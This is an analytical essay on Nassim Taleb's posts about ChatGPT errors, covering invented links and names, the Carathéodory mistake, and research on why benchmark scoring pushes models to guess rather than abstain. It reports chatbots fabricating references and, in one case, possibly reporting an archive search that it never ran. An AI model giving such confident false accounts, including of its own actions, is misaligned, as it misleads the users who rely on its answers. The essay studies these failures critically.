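# Nassim Nicholas Taleb on ChatGPT: invented facts, confident error and who can use it

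## What Taleb posted, and when

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, began posting about ChatGPT in February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released it. He posted on Twitter, which became X that July, and usually attached a screenshot of an answer he thought was wrong. He made three claims: that ChatGPT makes things up when it lacks the answer, that its errors result from how it is built, and that only someone who already knows a subject can use it safely.

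Taleb traded options before he turned to writing about probability. The podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Nassim Nicholas Taleb & Scott Patterson*, says he traded for 21 years. Ferriss also lists the five books of the *Incerto* (*Fooled by Randomness*, *The Black Swan*, *The Bed of Procrustes*, *Antifragile* and *Skin in the Game*), more than 70 technical papers and a professorship in risk engineering at New York University, from which Taleb has retired. Nearly all of this work concerns rare events with large consequences, a subject on which Taleb called himself "a one-trick pony". He is also combative online. He told Joseph Walker, in *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, that his Twitter fights over the meaning of correlation were fun, and that for him a little praise offsets "pages of hate".

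The central idea in his work is the fat tail. A quantity is fat-tailed when its rare extreme values dominate the total. Height is not fat-tailed, because biology limits it. Taleb told Walker that Australia may have someone 2.4 metres tall, but nobody 500 kilometres tall. Prices and the sizes of wars and pandemics have no such limit near their usual values. The difference shows in the average of all cases above a threshold. People who reach 100 live about two more years on average. In Taleb's illustration, companies with more than 10 million in sales average 15 million, and those with more than 2 billion average 3 billion, so the excess grows in proportion to the threshold. In the Pareto distribution, a standard model for such quantities, the average above a threshold K is K × α/(α − 1), where a smaller α means a fatter tail. Taleb's companies correspond to an α of 3.

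He did not put chatbots in this class of danger. "Once AI starts multiplying, let me know," he told Walker. His complaints about ChatGPT concern wrong answers to ordinary questions.

### How a chatbot writes an answer

ChatGPT runs on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. According to an explainer from Bocconi University, developers use as much internet text as they can get, after filtering out harmful content. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Wolfgang Pietsch, in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, stresses how simple the architecture is for what it achieves, with a vast number of vector and matrix operations and no prior hypotheses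 about language.

Answering a question uses the same prediction in a loop:

1. The program gathers the user's question, the conversation so far and OpenAI's own instructions into one stretch of text.
2. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next.
3. The program picks one token, usually from among the more probable, with some randomness.
4. The program adds that token to the text and goes back to step 2, until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

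For a question q and an answer made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, the probability of the whole answer is P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁). Each token's probability depends on the question and all the tokens before it, so an early mistake affects the rest of the answer.

The basic loop has no separate step that checks a claim against the world. After the words "the author of *The Black Swan* is Nassim Nicholas", almost all the probability falls on "Taleb", which is correct. For the Latin name of an obscure saint, the probability may spread over a dozen plausible-sounding names, and step 3 still picks one. The model can also continue with "I don't know". Developers train models further, partly on human ratings of answers, which can make that reply more or less likely. With web search, the program adds what it finds to the text in step 1, and the model predicts from the expanded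 text.

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Benzinga's *'Black Swan' Author Doesn't Want You To Write Your Research Paper* (2023) used the word in much the same sense, for such systems' tendency to produce fabricated information confidently. The term is unfortunate because it suggests a mind that sees things. The historian Bret Devereaux (2023), writing in *Collections* in the same month as Taleb's first posts, warned that chatbots exploit a human tendency to treat things that are not people as people. The definition used here doesn't assume such a mind, because it depends only on whether the statement is false and worded as fact.

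### The posts

Benzinga, a financial news site, and U.Today, a cryptocurrency news site, covered most of the posts, but they quoted some more fully than others. Taleb's verdict of February 2024 is available in full because Benzinga (2024) embedded it with several replies, and Benzinga's *Why Use ChatGPT* quotes parts of a follow-up. Benzinga's *Nassim Nicholas Taleb Exposes ChatGPT's Achilles Heel* includes the text of a May 2023 post on the diplomat Alexander Carathéodory. Benzinga's *'Black Swan' Author Gives Up On OpenAI's ChatGPT In Frustration* quotes only a few phrases from a complaint about a cycling map. The same article mentions an earlier post on "verbalism", Taleb's word for using central terms whose meaning shifts with context or wording.

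U.Today mostly paraphrased Taleb's posts in three articles. *"Black Swan" Author Nassim Taleb Issues Crucial ChatGPT Warning* (2024) covers an exchange about a saint's name, *'Black Swan' Author Taleb Blasts ChatGPT's Fundamental AI Mechanism* (2024) covers a second complaint from the same month, and *Stunning AI Prediction Comes From 'The Black Swan' Author Nassim Taleb* (2025) covers a post about medicine. The gist of a 2026 post about Wikipedia comes from a weaker source, AI Productivity's *AI Is Quietly Draining Wikipedia's Lifeblood*. Most of what is known about the screenshots' contents comes from these sites' reports.

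| Date | Subject of the post | Surviving text | ChatGPT on offer | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | An answer that Taleb takes as confirming his idea of "verbalism" | Benzinga, in paraphrase | GPT-3.5 | No |
| A Thursday later in February 2023 | Wrong links to an Atlanta cycling map | Benzinga, a few phrases | GPT-3.5 | No |
| May 2023 | Carathéodory, an Ottoman minister, as Greece's representative | Benzinga, quotation | GPT-3.5 free, GPT-4 paid | Paid only, from mid-May |
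| July 2023 | Wrong first names for the geneticist D. S. Falconer | Benzinga, in paraphrase | GPT-3.5 free, GPT-4 paid | Browsing off from 3 July; paid plugins still on |
| 18 February 2024 | "VERDICT ON ChatGPT": useable only by those who know the subject | Benzinga, full text | GPT-3.5 free, GPT-4 paid | Paid only |
| June 2024 | A run of wrong Latin names for Saint Sassine | U.Today, in paraphrase | GPT-4o | Yes, with limits for free users |
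| Late June 2024 | The same complaint again | U.Today, in paraphrase | GPT-4o | Yes, with limits for free users |
| About 1 March 2025 | LLMs and the problem of induction (how far past cases support general conclusions) | Subject only | GPT-4o, plus others for paying users | Yes |
| August 2025 | AI and medical education | U.Today, one phrase | GPT-5 | Yes |
| March 2026 | Wikipedia as a victim of AI | AI Productivity, in paraphrase | GPT-5 series | Yes |

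Not every entry is a complaint about a wrong answer. Taleb seemed pleased with the exchange behind the "verbalism" post, and in February 2024 he wrote that he used ChatGPT for condolence letters. By August 2025 he expected AI to change medical education by helping people who teach themselves. But he added that it "remains more educational than operational" and could not yet replace doctors.

The Wikipedia post is about readers, and its premise has support. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported page views about eight percent lower than a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *A changing internet*. The foundation blamed social networks as well as generative AI. If people increasingly get their facts from chatbot answers and never open the source pages, errors in those answers matter more than they did in 2023, because fewer readers will see the correct version.

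### What "ChatGPT" meant at each date

ChatGPT changed a great deal under the same name. In February 2023 it ran on GPT-3.5 and could not open a web page. Neowin's *OpenAI brings 70+ ChatGPT plugins and web search* explained that it drew on stored and outdated data. When Taleb asked it for a working link in the Atlanta episode, it therefore had no way to test one.

OpenAI gave paying users a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The same month, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced add-ons that let the chatbot fetch current information, run computations or use other companies' services. Digital Trends' *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything* (2023) reproduced a 12 May post in which OpenAI said it would extend web browsing and more than 70 plugins to all paying users over the following week. OpenAI switched browsing off on 3 July "out of an abundance of caution",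 according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing temporarily disabled* (2023), which also gives 2021 as the latest date of ChatGPT's own data.

ChatGPT may have had no web access when Taleb wrote the two mid-2023 posts. A paying user could have had it for part of May and almost none of July, and a free user had none in either month. Old data would not excuse the errors, though, because they concern Carathéodory, a nineteenth-century diplomat, and Falconer's genetics textbook, which dates from 1960.

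Browsing came back for paying users in September 2023. In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o and opened browsing to free users within limits, and by February 2025 anyone could search the web through ChatGPT. GPT-5 followed in August 2025. The Saint Sassine exchange is therefore the first failure in the table from a time when even a free account had some web access. The program may not have run a search, though, since a chatbot can have a search tool and answer without using it.

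By late 2026, ChatGPT differed even more from the chatbot of 2023. An entry for 28 October in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describes a trial, for some American subscribers, of an assistant called a "dot" that texts its user unprompted.

### What a screenshot can prove

A genuine screenshot of a wrong answer proves that the error can occur. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that ChatGPT never invents a link, or that the paid version had stopped getting names wrong. The title of Taleb's best-known book refers to the same logic, in which a single black swan refutes the statement that all swans are white.

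The posts don't show how often the error occurs. Suppose Taleb had posted six failures, and those were the only ones. The error rate would be 12 percent if he had asked 50 questions and 0.12 percent if he had asked 5,000, but the posts would look the same. News sites then selected further, because a correct answer about a cycling map isn't newsworthy.

Taleb knows this selection problem well from statistics. In January 2025 he described generating nine pairs of random variables, keeping the pair with the strongest apparent link, and getting a better fit than published papers report. Picking the most striking result from many tries can make noise look like a finding, and the same caution applies to a feed of failed ChatGPT answers.

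His questions are also unusual. He told Ferriss that he likes Aramaic, which is close to his native language, and that he had cycled for 17 hours the week before. He asked ChatGPT about a cycling map, an Ottoman diplomat, an early Christian saint and the Aramaic word for "son". He knows these subjects well enough to catch mistakes, but for several of them there is little text to train a model on. ChatGPT's failure rate on his questions is unknown, but it would probably be higher than the rate for someone asking about common facts.

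The surviving accounts seldom give the whole prompt, the model or the settings. Benzinga's article on Falconer is an exception because it distinguishes the paid version from a second attempt with "a few plugins". Because step 3 of the loop involves chance, the same question may get a right answer on the next try. In the Saint Sassine exchange, Taleb kept replying "no" and the chatbot kept producing new names, but each refusal became part of the text from which the model predicted its next reply, so five wrong names in one such conversation are closer to one failure than to five. The apology that called Taleb ChatGPT's "favorite flâneur" came from another user's screenshot, so it is weak evidence of anything, since a chatbot will write an apology on request.

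*Generative AI Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines a better-documented conversation, held in July 2026 with a paid version of ChatGPT, about an elementary argument in logic. Asked repeatedly whether the argument was sound, the chatbot went from a qualified yes to no and back to yes without receiving any relevant new information. This is good evidence that confident reversals still happened three years after Taleb's first posts, but one conversation can't show how often they happen. Measuring that would require fixing the questions beforehand, recording the model version, and counting right answers and refusals as well as errors.

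Taleb might well reply that the rate is the wrong thing to measure. He argued to Walker that in forecasting, how often someone is right matters less than how much money each outcome makes or loses. If the harm from errors is fat-tailed, a chatbot that is right 99 times in 100 can still do more harm than good. The objection is fair, and some cases support it. In 2023, for example, a court fined two New York lawyers $5,000 over case citations that ChatGPT had made up. Taleb's own screenshots, however, are little evidence of how much harm errors do or how often they happen. The wrong links to the Atlanta map seem to have wasted some of his time and made him lose his temper.

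## Invented links, names and quotations

In his complaints about wrong answers, Taleb conflates four faults. Fabrication is presenting something that does not exist, such as a link to a page nobody ever published. A plain factual error is a wrong detail about something real, as when ChatGPT described the Ottoman minister Carathéodory as Greece's representative. Failure to abstain is giving a specific answer when "I don't know" would have served the user better. Poor calibration is a mismatch between a model's confident tone or stated confidence and how often it is right.

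A single answer can be both a fabrication and a failure to abstain, but it can't show that a model is poorly calibrated. A model that labels a hundred answers "90 percent sure" and gets ninety of them right is perfectly calibrated, even though it gave ten wrong answers with high confidence.

### The Atlanta map

According to Benzinga, ChatGPT gave Taleb several incorrect links in February 2023 when he was looking for the Atlanta Bicycle Coalition's map. He complained of an "absence of wit" and announced, "I am done with it."

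The links were probably fabrications. Web addresses follow patterns that a model can easily imitate, such as an organisation's name, a slash and a word like "maps", so an address can look right whether or not the page exists. Benzinga didn't report where the links led, though, and a link to a real but irrelevant page would be an error rather than a fabrication. Either way, ChatGPT failed to abstain. It could have told Taleb to look for the map on the coalition's own site, and each bad link gave it more reason to do so. Taleb later encountered fabrication in condolence letters too, for which ChatGPT made up quotations and sayings, according to Benzinga.

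GPT models also invented scholarly references that year. Links Medicus' *GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show low accuracy in citing journal articles* (2023) reported the results of a research letter in *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal. Of the medical articles that GPT-4 cited, 21 percent did not exist. The estimate was 98 percent for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when Taleb asked for his map. The models invented more articles on narrow topics than on broad ones.

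Such inventions continued after ChatGPT gained web access. In 2025, two years and several models after the Atlanta case, ChatGPT showed the same fault when it gave Richard Murphy, who writes the blog Tax Research UK, a list of articles he had supposedly written. Some of the titles sounded wrong to him, so he checked three. None existed, although each came with an exact title and a dated web address. When he asked about them, ChatGPT replied that a search of his archive had found nothing. It is unclear whether ChatGPT had run that search, since it can generate a report of a search as easily as a title.

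### Falconer's first name

In early July 2023 Taleb posted an answer in which the paid version of ChatGPT called the Scottish geneticist D. S. Falconer "Mary Falconer". The D stood for Douglas. Another screenshot, apparently made with "a few plugins" switched on, gave the name as "Micheal" (Benzinga's spelling).

This is mostly a plain factual error. ChatGPT invented the first name, but the geneticist and his textbook are real, and a reader could still find the book from the surname and title. A reference to a nonexistent book would have wasted more of the reader's time. ChatGPT could easily have avoided the mistake by giving only the initials, which would have been a mild form of abstention.

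Some users replied that Taleb should try ScholarAI, a plugin for academic work, though they conceded that ChatGPT was not fully reliable. Such a plugin can help by supplying real bibliographic records. But Taleb had already used plugins in his second attempt, and ChatGPT still got the name wrong, perhaps because none of the plugins looked Falconer up.

Others told him to use ChatGPT for summaries, not exploratory research. That was better advice, because the user supplies the source and can check the summary against it. But a model can still contradict the text it was given. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it always answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. The model processes tokens rather than single letters, which makes letters hard to count.

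### The Latin name of Saint Sassine

In June 2024 Taleb asked ChatGPT for the Latin name of Saint Sassine, an early Christian martyr, and answered "no" to each name it offered. U.Today paraphrased him as complaining that ChatGPT produces nonsense when it does not know the answer.

The right name is very probably Sisinnius. Several churches in Lebanon are named after Mar Sassine ("Mar" is a Syriac title for saints). According to one account in Arab America's *A Quiet Mountain Gem* (2025), he was bishop of Cyzicus, a city on the Sea of Marmara in what is now Turkey, and died around 328. Saint-Laurent's *Sasin, bishop of Cyzicus* (2016), an entry in a scholarly database of Syriac saints, lists the same man and cites a study of saints venerated in Lebanon. The Orthodox Church in America's *Sisinius the Confessor, Bishop of Cyzicus* describes a bishop of the same city, under a more familiar name,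 who survived the emperor Diocletian's persecution and died in 325.

The feast days also match: OrthoChristian's *Sisinius the Confessor, Bishop of Cyzicus* gives 23 November for Sisinius, and the Middle East Council of Churches' *Saint of the Day, November 23* (2025) gives the same date for Sassine. Sisinnius, with a double n, is the usual Latin spelling of the Greek Sisinnios.

The accounts of his life disagree in places. Saint-Laurent's entry places the saint's martyrdom under Constantius, who became emperor in 337, but dates his death to 328. Such disagreements are common in accounts of early saints and don't affect the name.

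U.Today did not list the names that ChatGPT tried, so the evidence that they were all wrong is Taleb's "no". Some may have belonged to other saints, which would make them plain errors, and some may have been inventions. It is clearer that ChatGPT failed to abstain. Suppose its best candidate had a 40 percent chance of being right, the next 20 percent and the third 10 percent, with the other 30 percent spread thinly over many names. After one "no", the second candidate's chance would be 20/60, or a third. After another, the third candidate's would be 10/40, or a quarter. Every name would be more likely wrong than right when ChatGPT offered it. A more useful response would have been to present the best candidate as a guess and stop after one or two rejections.

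When Taleb repeated the complaint later that month, some users replied that ChatGPT is only a text generator, U.Today reported. Their reply has some merit. Two days later, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted a passage arguing that such a chatbot is "aimed at being convincing rather than accurate". According to the same passage, though, a chatbot's answers may still be better than chance, because people write more truth than falsehood, which may make true sentences more likely continuations.

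The reply works better as a warning than as a defence of ChatGPT, though, because "I don't know" is also text that ChatGPT could produce. Willison argued in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* that new users need to learn quickly that these tools can't be trusted for facts, which is much the same warning Taleb was giving.

When other users asked Taleb why he always criticised ChatGPT and never Microsoft's Copilot, he did not respond. They were right that the fault is not peculiar to ChatGPT, though that doesn't help a user who gets a false answer from it. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). All three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining: ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude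 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* traces guessing to two stages of training. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text whose sentences aren't labeled as true or false. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn it from examples and apply it to new words. But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only get one right if the date appeared in the training text and the model retained it.

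Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them plausible errors, and sort them by whether the model gives each a probability above a set threshold. The share that ends up on the wrong side is the misclassification rate. They prove that

rate of false statements generated ≳ 2 × misclassification rate,

leaving aside correction terms that are small for facts like birthdays. If the sorting goes wrong for 10 percent of the pile, the model will produce false statements at least about 20 percent of the time. This holds even when the training text contains no errors at all.

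They also estimate how many errors to expect for facts that follow no pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If many facts appear only once in the text, many others don't appear at all. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

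Good calibration doesn't prevent these errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already argued that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. If someone's birthday is missing from the training text, a model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated. The mistake is for the program to then pick a date, which will be wrong 364 times in 365.

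Saint Sassine's Latin name fits this account well, because few texts connect it with the Lebanese name. Falconer fits less well, because his textbook is widely cited. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that their theory predicts few invented references, since publications usually get several mentions, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. They suggest that a neural network may be worse at storing titles than a database. Falconer's case may also have a simpler explanation, because citations usually print only his initials, so the training text contains "Douglas" less often than it mentions his book.

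After pretraining, developers train the model further to answer questions well, and they compare versions on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing gives a higher average score than abstaining, even when p is only 1/365.

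If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 on average, which is above zero only when p is above 75 percent. For any penalty L, the threshold is L/(1 + L), so guessing is worthwhile above 50 percent when the penalty is 1 and above 90 percent when it is 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 beside the 75 percent threshold, but its formula gives 3, which the 2026 version uses.) Guessing the imaginary 40 percent candidate for Saint Sassine's name scores an average of 0.4 points under the usual marking and −1.4 points when a wrong answer loses 3.

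Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of their paper, shows the effect of this scoring with two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 52 percent.

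o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini. If each right answer added 1 point and each wrong answer subtracted 1, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, while a model that never answered would score 0.

This gives developers a reason to tolerate guessing. It doesn't show that benchmarks are the main cause, and gpt-5-thinking-mini is evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a little accuracy for far fewer errors. Human preferences also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so the training rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right.

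### How often models guess now

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, one of which asks in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. They ran each model first without changes and then with a consistency check, in which the model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

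| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

GPT-5 got 44 percent of the questions wrong and abstained on only 7 percent, which is close to what Taleb complained of in 2024. The check cut its errors by about two thirds. It also lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 7 points and reduced every other model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The questions are obscure, so the error rate on everyday ones should be much lower. The test was also not a controlled comparison between companies, but the abstention rates differ so much that frequent guessing can't be a fixed property of all language models.

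The researchers also tried telling the models how answers would be marked. When the question said that abstaining would earn half a point, equivalent to a penalty of 1 for errors, GPT-5's score under that penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18 per question and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Stating the stakes therefore helps, and users can do this in their own prompts.

At penalties of 3 and 9 for errors, the models abstained more often, but without the consistency check all four still scored below zero. This is a clear sign of overconfidence, because a program that wrote "I don't know" every time would have beaten them.

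A more accurate model does not necessarily abstain more often. Live in the Future, a little-known website, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, reached a record 57 percent accuracy on the knowledge benchmark AA-Omniscience but had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. These figures add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't both be shares of all the questions. The hallucination rate makes sense as the share of wrong answers among the questions GPT-5.5 did not get right. If so, the model answered a little under 40 percent of all the questions wrongly and abstained on about one in twenty.

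Several studies that Kalai and colleagues cite found that web search reduces these errors. The model can copy a link or a name from a search result instead of composing one. But the usual marking still rewards a guess when the search doesn't settle the question. For example, a search for Sisinnius turns up a bishop of Constantinople, a missionary martyred in the Alps and the bishop of Cyzicus, and the model still has to choose one or abstain.

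## Whether the errors follow from how the model is built

In May 2023 Taleb posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT had written that "Caratheodory Pasha actively participated in the Congress as a representative of Greece." Alexander Carathéodory represented the Ottoman Empire, not Greece, at the 1878 Congress of Berlin, where the European powers redrew the map of the Balkans after Russia defeated the Ottomans. In the post, which Benzinga quoted, Taleb treated the mistake as typical of ChatGPT, which he said "likes the obvious" and so misses "BY CONSTRUCTION the ironies and nuances of history".

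The words in capitals are about much more than one wrong answer. A mistake that comes from the design should persist for as long as chatbots work by predicting text, whereas one that comes from thin data or bad luck may disappear in the next model. Mind Matters' *The Core Problem with Large Language Models* (2026) takes the same view of language models in general, saying that their failures "are not incidental, easily fixable glitches".

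### Who represented whom in Berlin

Taleb was right about the delegation. The text of the peace treaty, reprinted as *Treaty between Great Britain, Germany, Austria, France, Italy, Russia, and Turkey* (1908), lists Carathéodory first among the sultan's three delegates. Greece was not a party to the treaty. It did send a delegation to Berlin, but the politician Theodoros Deligiannis led it, so ChatGPT gave Carathéodory someone else's role. According to the Presidential Library's *Treaty of Berlin 1878 concluded*, the Balkan states took no part in the congress's work, though other accounts say they were admitted to the sessions that concerned their own countries.

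Taleb's correction is itself misleading. He wrote that Carathéodory "was the foreign minister of the Grande Porte", meaning the Ottoman government. A reader would assume he held that post at the congress in Berlin, but the treaty lists him as minister of public works. He became foreign minister only in December 1878, five months after the congress, and resigned the next year. The slip is easy to make, since Britain, Germany, Austria and France all sent their foreign ministers.

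### The argument, premise by premise

Taleb's remark compresses an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. A language model favours what is most common in text.
2. A Greek name most often goes with Greece.
3. What matters in history is often the exception.
4. So the model will miss what matters.

A delegate's name is a decent guide to his country. Someone who saw only the names of the treaty's twenty delegates could easily place Bismarck, Salisbury and Gorchakov. They would probably go wrong on Carathéodory, on William Henri Waddington, who represented France, and on Paul d'Oubril, who represented Russia. Anyone who relied on names alone would be right most of the time but would miss the cases that interest Taleb.

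Greek names on the sultan's side are ordinary in books about Ottoman diplomacy, so whether Carathéodory was an exception depends on what one compares him with. In *Ein Buerokrat und Gelehrter aus Millet i Rum*, a thesis on his life, Efe describes how the Ottoman state opened new posts in its bureaucracy and diplomacy to non-Muslims in the nineteenth century. Several Greek families from Constantinople filled these posts, including the Carathéodorys. His father had been physician to Sultan Mahmud II. Mihneva and Kolev (2021), in *Berlin Congress 1878 Through the Eyes of Phanariot Alexander Karateodori Pashi*, call him a Phanariot, a member of the Greek elite named after the city's Phanar district. His fellow delegate Mehmed Ali Pasha was born Ludwig Detroit in Magdeburg.

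A bigger problem with the premise about history is that people write about exceptions. Newspapers report plane crashes but not the thousands of safe landings, and historians have written far more about the First World War than about any forgotten border skirmish. A model's training text therefore greatly overrepresents unusual events and underrepresents whatever few people wrote down, which includes many typical facts.

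### What the model conditions on

The remaining premise is that a model favours what is common. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make the best case for it in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They argue that a language model returns the statistically most likely continuation of a text and doesn't check it against the world unless developers attach another system that does. A model trained only on astrology would therefore give astrologically plausible answers. In an example they borrow from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, a model asked who first walked on the Moon answers "Neil Armstrong" because those words most often come next.

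But the example also shows what is wrong with Taleb's argument. Armstrong was exceptional, one person out of billions, and the model still gets him right because his name is the most likely continuation of that sentence. The model estimates what is common after those particular words rather than in general.

Pietsch describes a trained model as a huge collection of probabilistic laws, each linking a combination of preceding tokens to probabilities for the next one. Training determines which tokens affect those probabilities. Suppose a delegate with a Greek name represents Greece in nine sentences out of ten. In sentences that also contain "Pasha", an Ottoman title, the share might drop to one in twenty. A model that has learned this combination will write "the Ottoman Empire", even though Greek names usually go with Greece. Pietsch also points out that such models produce meaningful sequences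 found nowhere in their training text, which would be impossible if they only repeated common phrases.

Training makes the largest corrections where the text contradicts the model's expectation, which helps the model learn exceptions. The penalty for each token is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If a history book says that Carathéodory represented the Ottoman Empire and the model gave that continuation a probability of 5 percent, the penalty is about 3.0. At 90 percent, it is about 0.1. A model can still miss an exception if the training text mentions it too rarely or if the model has too little capacity to store it.

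ChatGPT got Carathéodory wrong even though its own sentence gave it useful context by calling him "Pasha". One possible reason is that it drew on descriptions of his relative Constantin Carathéodory, a far better-known mathematician whom reference works usually call Greek. The error may also have been chance. If the model had given the Ottoman Empire a probability of 70 percent and Greece 30, the program would still have written "Greece" about three times in ten. Neither explanation requires the error to be built in. The training method does affect which errors are likely, but it doesn't determine each one. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten was too dismissive in saying that next-token prediction describes only a "limited slice" of what a model does and that using it to argue that a model can't do something is "ridiculous".

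A more careful argument that the errors are structural starts from how models improve with scale. Their average penalty on new text follows a power law. It is proportional to D^(−x), where D is the amount of training text, and similar laws hold for model size and computing power. With x = 0.1, chosen here for illustration, ten times as much text would lower the penalty by about 21 percent, and halving it would take about a thousand times as much. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that these laws severely limit how far models can reduce the uncertainty of their predictions. This supports the view that some errors will remain at any affordable size, but it gives little indication of which ones. The penalty is also an average over every kind of token, so it isn't a rate of factual mistakes. Developers can also reduce false answers without enlarging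 the model, by training it to abstain or letting it look things up.

A weaker form of Taleb's remark does hold. Asked an open question, such as who Carathéodory was, a model will tend to give the details that most accounts include. Every statement in the answer could be correct, yet it could still omit the irony of a Greek defending the sultan's lands. Asking about the irony may well produce a good answer, because the question supplies the context, but only a user who already knows about it will think to ask.

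### A question about wars

The model's dependence on context answers Taleb's charge that it always chooses the obvious, but also leaves it open to another of his charges. In February 2023 he asked ChatGPT a question about his own subject, "Are wars fat-tailed processes?", and presented the reply as confirmation of his idea of verbalism, the use of central terms whose meaning changes with the context or wording.

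Taleb had worked on the question with the statistician Pasquale Cirillo. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), they studied about two thousand years of wars. Deaths in a war can't exceed the world's population, so the usual fat-tailed distributions, which have no upper limit, don't strictly apply. Cirillo and Taleb got round this by converting each death toll Y into

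φ(Y) = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where H is the world's population and L is the smallest toll they count. For a war that kills a small part of humanity, φ(Y) is almost the same as Y, but it grows without limit as Y approaches H. They estimated the tail on the converted figures and then converted back. The true average came out considerably higher than the average of the recorded wars, because the worst possible wars are too rare to have shown up in the record. They also found no trend in the time between very large wars, contrary to the popular thesis that violence has been declining.

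So the answer is yes for deaths per war. The word "process" makes the question harder because it can refer to the sizes of wars or to their timing, and the finding about the tail concerns only the sizes. "Fat-tailed" is also easy to use loosely. A fluent reply can start with the statistical meaning, shift to "wars are unpredictable" and end with "wars have lasting consequences" while each sentence sounds fine.

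Showing that a term's meaning shifts with the wording, however, takes several questions with logically connected answers, not a single reply. For example, one could ask whether war deaths are fat-tailed, whether a few wars account for most of the deaths, and whether the average death toll of past wars is a safe estimate for the future. Someone who uses "fat-tailed" as Taleb does has to answer yes, yes and no. A chatbot that answered yes to all three would be using the term without grasping the concept, which is verbalism in Taleb's sense, though plenty of people would fail the same test.

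### The sophist and the bullshitter

Joshua Levy, replying to Taleb, called ChatGPT the "ultimate sophist", aiming at plausibility rather than truth. Plato had accused the sophists, who taught rhetoric in ancient Greece, of the same thing. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in his essay *On Bullshit*, called such indifference to truth bullshit and distinguished it from lying, since a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's idea to the chatbot in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They separated "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They argued that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit.

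This is a fair description of basic text prediction, because the training penalty depends on which token came next in the text, whether or not the text is true. It fits less well once developers reward models for correct answers to questions with known solutions, as they now routinely do in mathematics and programming. Truth then affects the training, even if nobody would say that the model cares about it. The label is also no guide to how often answers are wrong, since text produced without any concern for truth can be accurate if its sources are.

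In *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette also uses the word "confident", but for a different reason. He argues that human knowledge contains contradictions because science is a debate in which rival theories coexist. A model trained on all of it will assert one thing or its opposite depending on the prompt, with equal confidence. More text doesn't help, because merging two confident claims gives "a confident contradiction, not doubt".

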